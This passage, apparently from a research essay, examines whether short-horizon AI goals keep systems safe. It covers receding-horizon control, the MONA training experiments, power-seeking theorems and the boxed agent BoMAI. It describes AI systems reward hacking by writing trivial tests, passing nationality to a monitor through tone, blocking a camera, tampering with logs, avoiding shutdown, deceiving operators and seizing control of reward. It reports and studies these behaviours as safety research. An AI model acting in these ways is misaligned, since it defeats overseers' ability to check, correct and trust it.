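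That cut is the clearest sign that the organisation has a long goal horizon. The board gave up something that this year's winners and newspapers would notice, to benefit prizes that its members wouldn't live to see. Annual accounts alone might not have prompted the cut. A fund that earns 3% a year after inflation and spends 4% can look healthy in any single year, yet it loses half its real value in about 70 years. Someone has to compare spending with returns over a much longer period and treat the decline as a failure, even though no current winner suffers from it.

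Even so, the board isn't maximising anything over endless time. To maximise total prize money, with no discount for delay, it would have to stop awarding prizes. At a 3% annual return, a century without prizes would make the fund 19 times larger, and the same reasoning would then justify waiting another century, as with Pollock's wine. Nobel's instruction to pay out every year prevents this, so the annual target protects the purpose of the endless goal.

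## Long-run results from short-horizon optimisers

The Nobel committees work one year at a time, yet the prizes have continued for more than a century. Engineers take a similar approach to oil refineries and chemical plants, which have no set end date. The controller plans over a short window that keeps moving forward. An AI system with a short goal horizon might serve a distant goal in much the same way, as long as something else accounts for what happens after its window ends.

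### Planning with a moving window

Engineers call this method receding-horizon control, or model predictive control. *On the Computational Consequences of Cost Function Design in Nonlinear Optimal Control* (2022) describes it as a repeating cycle. The controller solves a planning problem from the current state over a window of fixed length, say the next ten seconds. It carries out only the beginning of the plan, perhaps the first tenth of a second, and then plans another ten seconds from the new state, so the end of the window keeps moving forward.

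Suppose a walking robot's tilt doubles at every step unless a motor corrects it. If the tilt is x and the motor's push is u, the next tilt is 2x + u. Each step adds a penalty of x² + u², which grows with both the tilt and the strength of the push. The goal is to minimise the total penalty over endless time, with no discount. A controller with a window of N steps counts only the first N penalties.

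| Steps in the window | Next tilt, as a share of the present tilt | Total cost over endless time, from a tilt of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200% | Infinite |
| 2 | 100% | Infinite |
| 3 | 50% | 4.333 |
| 4 | 40% | 4.238 |
| No limit | 38.2% | 4.236 |

With a window of one step, the controller counts only the present tilt, which it can't change, and the penalty for pushing. It therefore doesn't push, and the robot falls over. With a window of four steps, it comes within 0.05% of the best possible result for an endless, undiscounted goal. A short window is enough because an uncorrected tilt grows quickly, becoming eight times as large in three steps.

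An orchard is much harder to manage this way. Suppose planting a tree costs 1, and the tree brings in 10 five years later. A keeper who plans three years ahead sees only the cost and doesn't plant. A year later, the harvest from a new tree is still five years away, so the moving window never reaches it and the keeper never plants. A six-year window would include the harvest, and the keeper would plant every year.

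### Putting a value on the end of the window

The keeper can also solve the problem without a longer window by adding a terminal value to each plan's score, which is an estimate of how good the plan's final state is. If the keeper counts a growing tree as worth 10, planting scores best even with a one-year window.

For the robot, the right terminal cost is 4.236 times the square of the final tilt, because that is the lowest possible cost of everything afterwards. A controller that adds this cost needs to look only one step ahead to choose the best push. Kunisch and Pfeiffer (2018), in *The Effect of the Terminal Penalty in Receding Horizon Control*, explain that an exact terminal cost always makes the method optimal. They also prove, for one class of problems, that the error from an approximate terminal cost shrinks exponentially as the window gets longer.

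Engineers can instead require every plan to end in a safe state. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that this prevents short-sighted plans but makes the controller suboptimal, and that the controller may need a longer window to find any plan at all. If the walking robot had to be upright after one step, the total cost would be 5, about 18% more than the minimum. If the motor were too weak to get it upright that quickly, no one-step plan would qualify.

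With a good terminal value, the length of the window may hardly matter. *Safe Model Predictive Control Approach for Non-holonomic Mobile Robots* (2022) reports that window length had only a minor effect on how well robots followed a path when the controller used a terminal cost, but a considerable effect when it didn't. According to *Suboptimality analysis of receding horizon quadratic control with unknown linear systems* (2023), the best window may be a single step or endless, depending on how the errors in the model compare with those in the terminal value.

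Game-playing programs use the same combination. Bertsekas (2024) points out in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* that model predictive control is designed much like AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero uses its learned value function as the terminal value. An engineer can calculate the terminal value for a walking robot, but nobody can calculate it for a business decision, though a person may be able to judge it.

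### A billion dollars from an AI that cares only about now

Carlsmith imagines a user who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. The user asks an AI system for a plan, then for new steps as circumstances change. The system optimises only for the reward the user gives its latest proposal. Carlsmith suggests that it may be best to think of the system as a succession of agents, each with a very short horizon.

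The user may still get the billion dollars. If the system is rewarded only for proposals that really lead towards that goal, its best strategy today is to find steps that will work over the whole year. It may have to reason about the next twelve months in great detail to earn a reward that arrives within minutes.

The arrangement works only if the system can't seize control of the reward and the user can tell whether a proposed next step is good, including whether it is legal and ethical. The user doesn't need to think of the step, but judging it is still hard because it requires estimating how the step changes the prospects for the rest of the year. A user who rewarded only this month's revenue would get a business that never invests.

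The user's mistakes in judging plans also matter more when the search is powerful. Suppose the user would mistake one worthless plan in a thousand for a brilliant one. A consultant who suggests three plans is unlikely to hit on such a plan. A system that considers 100,000 worthless plans will find about a hundred that the user would think brilliant, and it is likely to propose one because the user would rate it highly. Carlsmith notes that this kind of failure produces plans that look good but don't work, rather than plans for an AI takeover.

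He lists four reasons why someone might accept the example and still be pessimistic:

- The long-run tasks that matter most for AI safety may be too hard for people to check, let alone do. Eliezer Yudkowsky's favoured example is building steerable nanotechnology.
- Developers may not have enough control over an AI system's goals to build one that cares only about the short term.
- Someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term system into a dangerous long-term optimiser.
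- Training systems directly on long-run goals may simply produce better results.

Carlsmith thinks all four concerns are fair, but he still considers the arrangement quite a bit safer than an AI system with a long-run goal of its own. He also expects short-horizon systems could do much of the research needed to make AI safe, such as finding bugs, running short experiments and writing papers under supervision.

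### Would people with short-horizon AI keep up?

Developers will be tempted to build AI systems with long-run goals if those systems clearly outperform people who use short-horizon ones. In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that long-run systems probably wouldn't have this advantage. They accepted, for the sake of argument, that someone would build a powerful AI with long-term goals, but doubted that only such systems would be powerful in the areas that matter. They reasoned that AI would have to defeat people who had short-term AI on their side to take control. They imagined a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing with a firm run entirely by AI.

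Barak and Edelman's main argument is that superior intelligence helps less as the horizon gets longer. A sophisticated weather model forecasts the next few days much better than a simple one, but its advantage shrinks at longer range. They think companies and countries are similarly unpredictable, so an elaborate strategy of moves and countermoves would gain little. An AI adviser that could explain how each decision would raise revenue or market share might then be about as useful as an AI chief executive that asked its board for blind trust.

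The essay also cites scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Chief executives of large firms scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors, though the executives earned three times as much. Paul Christiano considered this the weakest part of the essay. Running a company also takes experience and abilities that the tests don't measure, and firms don't always choose the best candidate.

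The comparison with weather has limits too. One commenter objected that resources and technology accumulate, whereas a weather system loses all trace of its starting point. Nobody can predict share prices fifty years ahead, but after fifty years a fund that grows by 6% a year will be about 60% larger than one of the same initial size that grows by 5%. A long-run planner can therefore gain a great deal without detailed forecasts. But this advantage isn't exclusive to AI, since a human investor can also choose the faster-growing fund.

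Christiano agreed that AI would probably have its greatest advantage in short, well-defined tasks, and that a deliberate focus on such systems could significantly postpone the danger. His main objection was that developers who wanted only short-term work might lengthen their systems' horizons anyway. In his example, an AI system writes software for a business. The business could judge the code by reading it alongside the system's explanation, or it could run the code and see what users say in the first hour. Running the code usually reveals more, so competition favours doing that.

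A system rewarded for results in the first hour has a reason to fake user reports or tamper with the logs. Suppose the business finds out a month later and trains the system not to do this. The system may learn not to tamper, or it may learn only to avoid tampering that someone would discover within a month. In the second case, its behaviour now depends on what happens a month ahead, and retraining after each later discovery can extend that horizon further.

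Simply choosing between systems can have the same effect. If 95% of candidate systems care only about the first hour and tamper, while 5% have long-term goals and behave well for now, a business that rejects every system it catches tampering will be left with the 5%. Christiano's "wild" guess was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022.

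Edelman replied that tampering would hurt the businesses that used these systems, much as a dishonest employee would, giving them strong reasons to prevent it. To escape notice, the systems would have to hide nearly all of its effects. Christiano answered that if a problem is common enough to hurt profits, a business can often remove it quickly with more training. This worries him because the visible problem disappears whether the training has made the system honest or just more careful not to be caught. Edelman's reply shows that businesses would try to stop the tampering, but not that they would choose a method that works.

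Training has changed since this exchange. Barak and Edelman expected powerful systems to come from training on short stretches of activity, partly because it is hard to learn from a distant reward. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, only about 0.6% of attempts get through 100 steps. Yet developers now train agents on attempts with dozens of steps and a single reward at the end. This makes it harder to rely on short training episodes to keep an agent's goals short-term, though these attempts still last hours at most, not the years that Barak and Edelman had in mind.

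### Training on single steps with a far-sighted overseer

If rewarding later results gives a system reasons to manipulate them, developers could stop using later results in training. In 2014 Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which would choose the action their overseer would rate most highly instead of the one with the best consequences. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned a similar idea into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), and tested it.

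Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to all the reward that follows it. MONA uses only two quantities:

score of an action = reward at this step + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later, which the overseer must make without seeing the action's results. The agent then has a reason to influence this step's reward and approval, and perhaps to mislead the overseer, but no reason to prepare a trick that would raise its reward at a later step.

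Approval has the same role here as the terminal value in receding-horizon control. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the expected future reward under the best policy, the single-step agent acts optimally over the long run. If it equals the future reward a human expert would get from that point, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for writing correct tests, however easy they were, and then for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests that a bad program could pass, so its reward was high but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs.

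Barak and Edelman had discussed almost the same trick. They argued that a system wouldn't learn to write a faulty test in one task to make rewards easier to earn in a later one, because training would score each task separately. The MONA experiment supports their reasoning, but it also shows that the protection is fragile, since the trick appeared as soon as the two tasks shared one reward total.

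In another setting, a model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then accept or reject them using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to pass the information through its tone. It described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and scored higher than any model could without using nationality. With MONA, it reached roughly the best score possible without that information. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results hardly changed, so the penalty can't have led the model to hide the information.

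The last setting was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then collect a reward for pushing both in. Agents with longer horizons learned to do this, but agents that optimised over only a few steps didn't. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task, but at some horizons it still did well without cheating.

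A longer horizon generally, but not always, makes an agent more capable and more likely to cheat. Farquhar and colleagues describe a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other would produce this result.

### What the overseer's foresight costs

MONA limits an agent to plans whose value the overseer can see in advance. In a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be very hard to learn with MONA, because an expert overseer wouldn't have approved it. They intend the method for systems whose plans are too complex for people to evaluate. They don't recommend it for current systems, where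 developers can still mostly detect and correct cheating.

The method also does not prevent cheating within a single step. For example, the programming model could still write code that recognises the expected tests and prints the right answers. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough to check.

Giving the overseer better information can bring the original problem back. In the loan task, the researchers based approval on the result a separate, fixed model got when it completed the task. The agent learned to signal nationality to that model, and the cheating returned. This is a serious difficulty if Christiano is right about competition. Developers have a reason to use results, because results make approval better informed. But the more approval depends on results, the closer MONA comes to ordinary reinforcement learning.

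Most overseers will also be less reliable than those in the experiments. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect approval in the camera task with classifiers trained on examples to predict intended behaviour and cheating.

| Training method | Cheated | Completed the task as intended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
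| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The learned overseer's 0% is weak evidence that it prevents cheating, because the agent usually failed at everything and so had little opportunity to cheat. Heath trained this agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and longer training might have improved its behaviour or taught it to cheat. The first two rows come from data that the original researchers released, so they aren't an independent replication.

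The evidence for MONA is therefore encouraging but narrow. Both language tasks had only two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024. These experiments do not show that an overseer can supply enough foresight for an agent that works for days.

### Where the long-run goal is

In Carlsmith's example, the user has the long-run goal and the AI system supplies the skill to pursue it. As Christiano argued in his reply to Soares, people could redirect such a system by asking for something else, and it would have no reason to resist.

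The answer is less clear for an agent trained with MONA, because its overseer acts during training. Afterwards, the agent keeps the habits that the overseer approved, much as the walking robot keeps a terminal cost that an engineer calculated. An agent with these habits can produce long-run results without any goal that extends past the current step. But training might also have given it other goals. Farquhar and colleagues claim only that MONA removes reinforcement learning's incentive for multi-step tricks. They cite Richard Ngo's warning that models may learn to optimise in ways their training doesn't directly encourage.

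The test of changing only what happens after a certain date also works on the whole arrangement. Suppose a factory could save money now by using a material that will poison the local water in fifty years. An AI system that optimises only its next reward will propose the material if the user ignores the poison when rating proposals, and avoid it if the user penalises it. The whole arrangement therefore has the same horizon as the user's ratings. If the user counts only the bank balance on 31 December, that horizon is finite, however many steps the arrangement takes.

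If overseers consider later generations when they rate the system's actions, and each hands the job to a successor who does the same, the system and its overseers together can reasonably count as an indefinite-horizon optimiser. The goal has no end date, although the work will stop if people ever stop overseeing it. How well the goal is optimised depends on the overseers' forecasts. If they can't tell which of two actions would be better in a thousand years, their ratings can't guide the system towards the better one.

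The overseer could be a program, which is one reason Carlsmith worries that others could easily make a short-horizon system dangerous. Someone could write a program that prompts the system for the next step towards a distant goal, carries out that step, rewards the system if the step looks promising, and repeats the process. Together, the program and the system would pursue the goal for as long as the program ran, even though the system optimised only for its next reward.

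## Instrumental convergence when goals have an end

If an AI system's goal ends soon, the system has less time to use any power it gains. For example, suppose an agent makes one unit a day of whatever it values, but could instead spend 10 days building a tool and then make two units a day. With a deadline T days away, it makes T units without the tool and 2(T − 10) with it, so building the tool increases its total only if the deadline is more than 20 days away.

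If the agent has no deadline but discounts by a factor γ per day, its total is 1/(1 − γ) without the tool and 2γ¹⁰/(1 − γ) with it. Building the tool then gives a higher total only if γ¹⁰ is above ½, or γ above about 0.933. A more capable agent might build the same tool in one day, which would lower the thresholds to a deadline of 2 days and a γ of 0.5.

| Days of building | Output afterwards | Pays if the deadline is more than | Pays if γ is above |
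| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 times | 20 days away | 0.933 |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 days away | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1,000 times | 10.01 days away | 0.501 |
| 365 | 1,000 times | 365.4 days away | 0.981 |

A short horizon therefore protects people only from agents that are slow to gain power. A large enough reward can outweigh heavy discounting, but no reward can justify a project that would finish after the deadline.

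A risk of failure raises these thresholds. If the 10-day project has a 40% chance of failing and leaving the agent with nothing, it is worth doing only if the deadline is more than 60 days away or γ is above 0.982. If the chance of failure is 50% or more, the project is never worth doing, even for an agent that cares about all of the future.

Tools that help to build better tools have the opposite effect. Suppose every further 10 days of building doubles the agent's output again. The agent should then keep building while more than 20 days remain. With a deadline one year away, it would spend 350 days building and 15 days making what it wants, at 34 billion times the original rate. Physical limits would stop the doubling long before that, but an agent with a one-year goal could evidently spend most of the year gathering resources.

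### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The tool helps with any goal that the agent can measure in units. In 2021 the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove something more general, for agents that might have almost any reward function. Their world has a finite number of states, and their agent discounts later rewards by γ. As Thorstad explains, they define the power of a state s as:

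Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the expected value of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V is the highest discounted total the agent can get from s, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which shouldn't count as power. The expectation averages over all the reward functions the agent might have. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense measures how well an agent could do from a state, on average, if we didn't know its goal.

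For example, suppose an agent can either shut itself down for good or go into a hallway. From the hallway, it must enter one of three rooms and stay there forever. The rewards for shutdown, the hallway and each room are independent random numbers, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The power of shutdown is ½, the average of one such number. The power of the hallway is ¾ whatever the value of γ, because that is the average of the highest of three such numbers.

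The share of reward functions that make the hallway the better choice does depend on γ. The agent should avoid shutdown if the reward for shutdown is lower than (1 − γ) times the hallway's reward plus γ times the best room's. With these random rewards, the probability of that is ½ + γ/4.

| γ | Share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown |
| --- | --- |
| Close to 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% |
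| 0.9 | 72.5% |
| 0.99 | 74.75% |
| Close to 1 | 75% |

When γ is close to 1, only the four lasting outcomes matter, and each is equally likely to be the best, so shutdown is the best choice a quarter of the time. When γ is close to 0, the agent compares shutdown only with the hallway, so each is the better choice half the time. (At exactly 0, the agent cares only about the state it is already in, so all its actions are equally good.) With a thousand rooms, the hallway would be the better choice about half the time when γ was close to 0, rising towards 99.9% of the time as γ approached 1.

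A deadline has a similar effect. If only T steps count after the choice, the share is ¾ − 1/(4T), which is 72.5% at ten steps. So the tendency to avoid shutdown doesn't require an endless goal. The distance to the rooms matters more. If the agent had to pass through 100 places with random rewards before reaching the rooms, the share at γ = 0.99 would be only about 59%.

Turner and colleagues' general theorems don't assume that rewards are independent. They apply to any assignment of rewards to states, and compare states across all the ways of shuffling those rewards. Suppose that, after some relabelling of states, one state offers every pattern of future visits that another offers. Then the first state has more power than the second under at least as many shuffles as the reverse. A second theorem shows that, under similar conditions, moving towards the larger set of options is optimal at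 least as often as moving towards the smaller one. Both theorems hold for every γ below 1, but they allow ties, so they don't imply a strong tendency at every γ.

Their claim about shutdown concerns agents that maximise average reward, which corresponds to γ approaching 1. They also conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the theorems to many kinds of suboptimal decision-making and shows that the tendency to seek power grows with the amount of power at stake. He also predicts, without proving it, that most formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world.

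### When only the final result counts

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach a similar conclusion without discounting. They model a universe made up of separate regions. The agent acts in every region at each step, and some actions produce resources that it can use in other regions. Its last action must be to halt, and its score depends only on the state of the universe at that point. The agent decides when to halt, so its horizon is indefinite.

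They prove that every best plan includes taking resources from a region the agent doesn't care about if doing so causes no net loss of resources and allows a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them.

One example is a universe made of bits. Burning a bit destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and changing a 0 into a 1 uses one unit. Suppose an agent wants as many 1s as possible in its own region, which contains ten 0s. People live in another region of ten bits, and the agent doesn't care what happens there. Using only its own region, the agent can burn five bits to change the other five, for a score of 5. If it burns all ten of the people's bits instead, it can score 10. The best plan therefore destroys the people's region completely, even though the agent's goal ends when it halts.

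The agent would gain from the people's region only if it had a seventh step, so a six-step deadline would help. In each region, the agent can burn at most one bit and change at most one bit per step. If something stopped it after six steps, it could produce at most five 1s, and its own region supplies enough energy for that.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to argue against the suggestion that a powerful AI would leave Earth alone because space contains far more resources. Resources elsewhere are no reason to leave Earth's untouched, unless taking Earth's would use up more than it gained. But the model's agent knows the consequences of everything it does, and it exists outside the universe it acts on, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit makes survival awkward to model.

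Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops the regions as well as the discount. His agent moves through a finite decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events, and only the final outcome it reaches has utility. To represent ignorance about the agent's goal, he draws the utilities at random in a way that favours no outcome over another. If one branch offers a choice between two outcomes and another offers a choice among three different ones, the second branch contains the best of the five 60% of the time.

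Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but he also proves that we often can't use it to predict what an agent will do. Suppose one option guarantees a choice between two outcomes, while another gives a 50% chance of choosing among a hundred outcomes and a 50% chance of one fixed outcome. An agent that would love one outcome and cares little for the rest will usually gamble, while an agent that would be happy with nearly anything has more reason to take the guaranteed choice. Without knowing something about the agent's goal, we can't say which option gives it more power. An option that offers absolute power avoids this problem, because an agent that could pick any outcome would do at least as well as with any other option. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of near-absolute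 power.

### Objections to the theorems

Thorstad argues that an agent may find power useful without being willing to do anything to get it, just as he would find money useful but would not rob a bank. The case for catastrophe therefore needs a much stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

How much an agent's other values restrain it depends on its horizon. Suppose the agent counts the harm from building the 10-day tool as a loss of 100 units. With a deadline T days away, the tool gains it T − 20 units, so the harm deters it for deadlines up to 120 days away. With γ = 0.99, the gain is about 81 units and the harm still deters it, but with γ = 0.999, the gain is about 980 units and the harm does not. If the agent cares equally about every day for ever, no finite penalty is large enough to deter it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a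 general version of this, in which an agent leaves a region alone only if it cares about that region more than it would gain from stripping it. A rule that the agent will not break for any gain would still restrain it, so Thorstad's point still holds for agents with such rules, and is weakest for agents that weigh everything against an endless total.

Thorstad also argues that Turner and colleagues' results don't address whether an agent would disempower people. The results concern avoiding shutdown, which an agent could do without trying to disempower anyone. Turner and colleagues define "power" as the ability to achieve goals, which an agent might use to save whales. They also don't show that keeping options open leads to taking all available resources. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might close off options, because it would leave fewer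 agents to interact with. This is a fair criticism of Turner and colleagues' conjecture, but it has less force against Benson-Tilsen and Soares, whose agent strips the people's region as a direct consequence of its goal.

Another of his objections replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland contains 97 states and the hallway still leads to three rooms, 97% of random reward functions favour Dreamland as γ approaches 1. People could then neutralise a dangerous AI by telling it about Dreamland, unless a sensible agent would see that all 97 states are much the same. But if a sensible agent would treat them as one state, the number of states is not a good guide to what agents want.

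The objection succeeds in this respect, and it also applies to Tarsney's random utilities, since his percentages depend on how finely one divides the outcomes. It doesn't affect the tool, which is worth the resources it takes however one counts the possible goals.

Thorstad's last objection is that we can learn little about real agents by shuffling rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could swap those numbers on paper, but he could not easily have ended up with the swapped values. Likewise, developers don't pick an AI system's goals at random. The objection is strongest for outcomes that come up in training, because training would penalise a system that preferred robbery. It is weaker for outcomes that training never tests, such as what happens years after an episode ends.

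Tarsney gives a similar answer to the worry that developers will specify goals badly. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research. But Turner writes in his thesis that an AI may know exactly what people want and still not do it. A model's answers in a conversation are also weak evidence of how an agent would act if it had a lot to gain. Tarsney himself is unsure how hard it will be to remove unwanted tendencies from AI agents. He also mentions Nathaniel Sharadin, a philosopher who has broader doubts about instrumental convergence.

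### Deadlines, one-off goals and goals to keep something so

"A goal with an end" can mean quite different things.

| Type of goal | Example | When the agent's reason to hold power ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline | Make as many units as possible by Friday | On Friday |
| One-off, at any time | Prove a certain conjecture | When success is certain, if it ever is |
| Maintenance | Keep a lamp lit | Never, unless the lamp goes out for good |

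An agent with a one-off goal could finish and stop, unlike one with a maintenance goal. But if it doesn't care when it succeeds, it can spend as long as it likes gathering resources first. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turns the whole Earth into computing resources to improve its chance of proving one conjecture. A thousand years of preparation would be worthwhile to such a machine if it raised the chance of success by even a billionth.

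An agent that maximises the probability that it has succeeded may keep acquiring resources even after it finishes its task. Suppose it has written a proof and estimates a 1% chance that the proof contains a mistake. Each independent check finds and corrects a mistake nine times out of ten. After one check the chance of a mistake is 0.1%, after two it is 0.01%, and after ten it is one in a trillion. Each check lowers the chance by less than the one before, but still lowers it. If checking uses up nothing the agent cares about, it always has a reason to run another check, and to acquire the computers for it.

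Several changes to the goal would stop this. If each check counted against the agent as much as a one-in-a-million chance of failure, it would stop after four. A deadline would limit it to the checks it could finish in time. The designers could also make it a satisficer, which accepts any plan with at least a 99% chance of success. Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that a satisficer may not be safe, because building a powerful maximiser is one very reliable way to pass the threshold.

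In an online exchange about short-term goals, one participant compared two people holding an apple. Someone who wants to bite it immediately needs no resources or strategy to do so. Someone who wants to bite it in a trillion years has a reason to secure every resource they can, because they have to protect themselves and the apple from competitors, accidents and decay until then. They would also have to settle what will count as "me" and "apple" by that time.

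Both goals involve a single bite at a fixed time, but only the immediate bite is safe, because it leaves the agent no time to do anything else. The danger depends on how much the agent could do before the end date to make success more likely, so an end date alone doesn't make a goal safe. Discounting would also make the distant bite less dangerous. At γ = 0.99 per year, a bite delayed by 917 years or more is worth less than a ten-thousandth of an immediate one.

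Another participant objected that an AI trained to bite apples would have learned to make apple-eating more likely, so after finishing the first apple it would arrange to eat apples for ever. This might happen, but it doesn't follow from the training. As with the chess program that trained on single games, the training fits a goal about the current apple and a goal about apples in general equally well.

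### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes an agent whose goal ends before outside power could help achieve it. The agent, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), tries to maximise only its reward for the current episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads the text it prints on a screen and types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the episode's remaining rewards are all 0.

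Power over the outside world wouldn't help BoMAI increase its reward for the current episode, because it can affect that world only through the operator, who can't leave until the episode's rewards are final. By contrast, BoMAI's designers argue that AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, would take over the world if it could, because it could then give itself the maximum reward for the rest of its life.

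BoMAI's indifference depends on several assumptions, and each protects against a different failure.

| Assumption | What could happen if it is false |
| --- | --- |
| BoMAI values only this episode's reward | It persuades the operator to do something outside that raises its rewards in later episodes |
| No information leaves the room during an episode | It gets outside help, or takes control of its reward, before the episode ends |
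| Rewards are final when the door opens | It has the operator start a process that changes them afterwards |
| BoMAI believes all of this | It acts on the outside world for a reward that never comes |

The last assumption is the hardest to secure, because BoMAI has to learn how its world works. The computer stores each reward in its memory, so BoMAI might learn a model in which its reward is the stored number, which a tricked operator could have someone alter later. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this model fits everything BoMAI has observed as well as the correct one does.

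To address this, BoMAI gives such theories less weight from the start. Each theory is a program that predicts observations and rewards. It can use unlimited memory between episodes but only a fixed amount during one. Each extra bit allowed during an episode multiplies the theory's starting weight by β, a number below 1. A theory that keeps track of the outside world during the episode should need more memory than one that treats it as frozen. With β = ½, a theory that needs 20 extra bits starts with about a millionth of the weight it would otherwise have.

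They then assume that every sufficiently accurate theory of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the truth. If so, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless theories approaches 1 as β shrinks towards 0. If the assumption were false, the penalty could favour a dangerous theory. The evidence for the assumption is thin. Among programs that scored above the median on a public set of learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. This supports the idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but the programs were far simpler than BoMAI.

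Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, also show that BoMAI would be useful. It explores by letting a human mentor take over, like the cautious explorer that Cohen, Catt and Hutter proposed. The probability that the mentor takes over shrinks to zero, and BoMAI's reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. The proof requires the true world to be among BoMAI's theories, which means BoMAI has to simulate the entire world many times over, so nobody could build it as described.

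The safety result also concerns only what happens eventually. For the period before that, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) argue informally in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* that BoMAI should learn very early that it gets no more reward once the door opens, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

Although BoMAI is indifferent to the outside world, it could still cause harm there because it has a reason to influence the operator, who is in the room. It might offer a convincing but wrong answer, which the operator then uses outside. The authors suggest asking BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument against its earlier answer. BoMAI might also threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. They reply that it can carry out such a threat only through the operator, who could prevent the damage by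 doing nothing after leaving. This defence works if the operator recognises the danger, but an operator whom BoMAI had deceived might carry out its plan unknowingly.

### An agent that plans for the long term

Without the room and the short episodes, Michael Cohen expects a very different result. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an advanced agent that must learn its goal from what it observes. Suppose people send it a high reward whenever they are pleased with its work. It may conclude that its goal is to please them, or that its goal is to receive the high reward. No observation can rule out the second theory, because the agent learns about people's satisfaction only through the reward. It therefore has a reason to take control of the reward and send itself the maximum.

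An agent's horizon determines how much it would do to keep control of its reward. Suppose the agent has seized that control and receives a reward of 1 a day, with a daily chance of one in 10,000 that people take back control for good. An agent that values all future rewards equally can expect about 10,000 more. Halving the risk would bring it another 10,000, so it would put great effort into reducing the risk. An agent that cares only about today's reward would gain 0.00005 from the same reduction. The long-term agent would still benefit from every further reduction, which is why it might compete with people for resources. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports the researchers' conclusion that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would leave people without the energy to grow food.

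The argument rests on six assumptions. In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen estimates how likely people are to survive advanced AI, using figures he considers optimistic. He gives a 48% chance that governments or other groups stop anyone from deploying dangerous systems, a further 3% that hardly anyone is careless enough to build them, and a further 10% that at least one assumption fails for every such system. That leaves a 39% chance of catastrophe. These figures are personal judgements. The essay's main argument excludes myopic agents and agents that stay close to imitating humans.

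Critics object that an agent trained with rewards need not want reward. A chess program could earn high rewards just by trying to win. Cohen agrees about chess but argues that an agent with broad skills must sometimes pursue reward deliberately. If someone gives it an unfamiliar video game and lets it play 50 times, it has to work out what raises the score and do that. It would probably find that this strategy works elsewhere too.

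The example shows that a capable agent must be able to treat reward as a target, but not that it would value reward for its own sake or care about rewards after the fiftieth game. Someone who plays a new game well also works out what raises the score, and most players stop caring about the score when the game is over.
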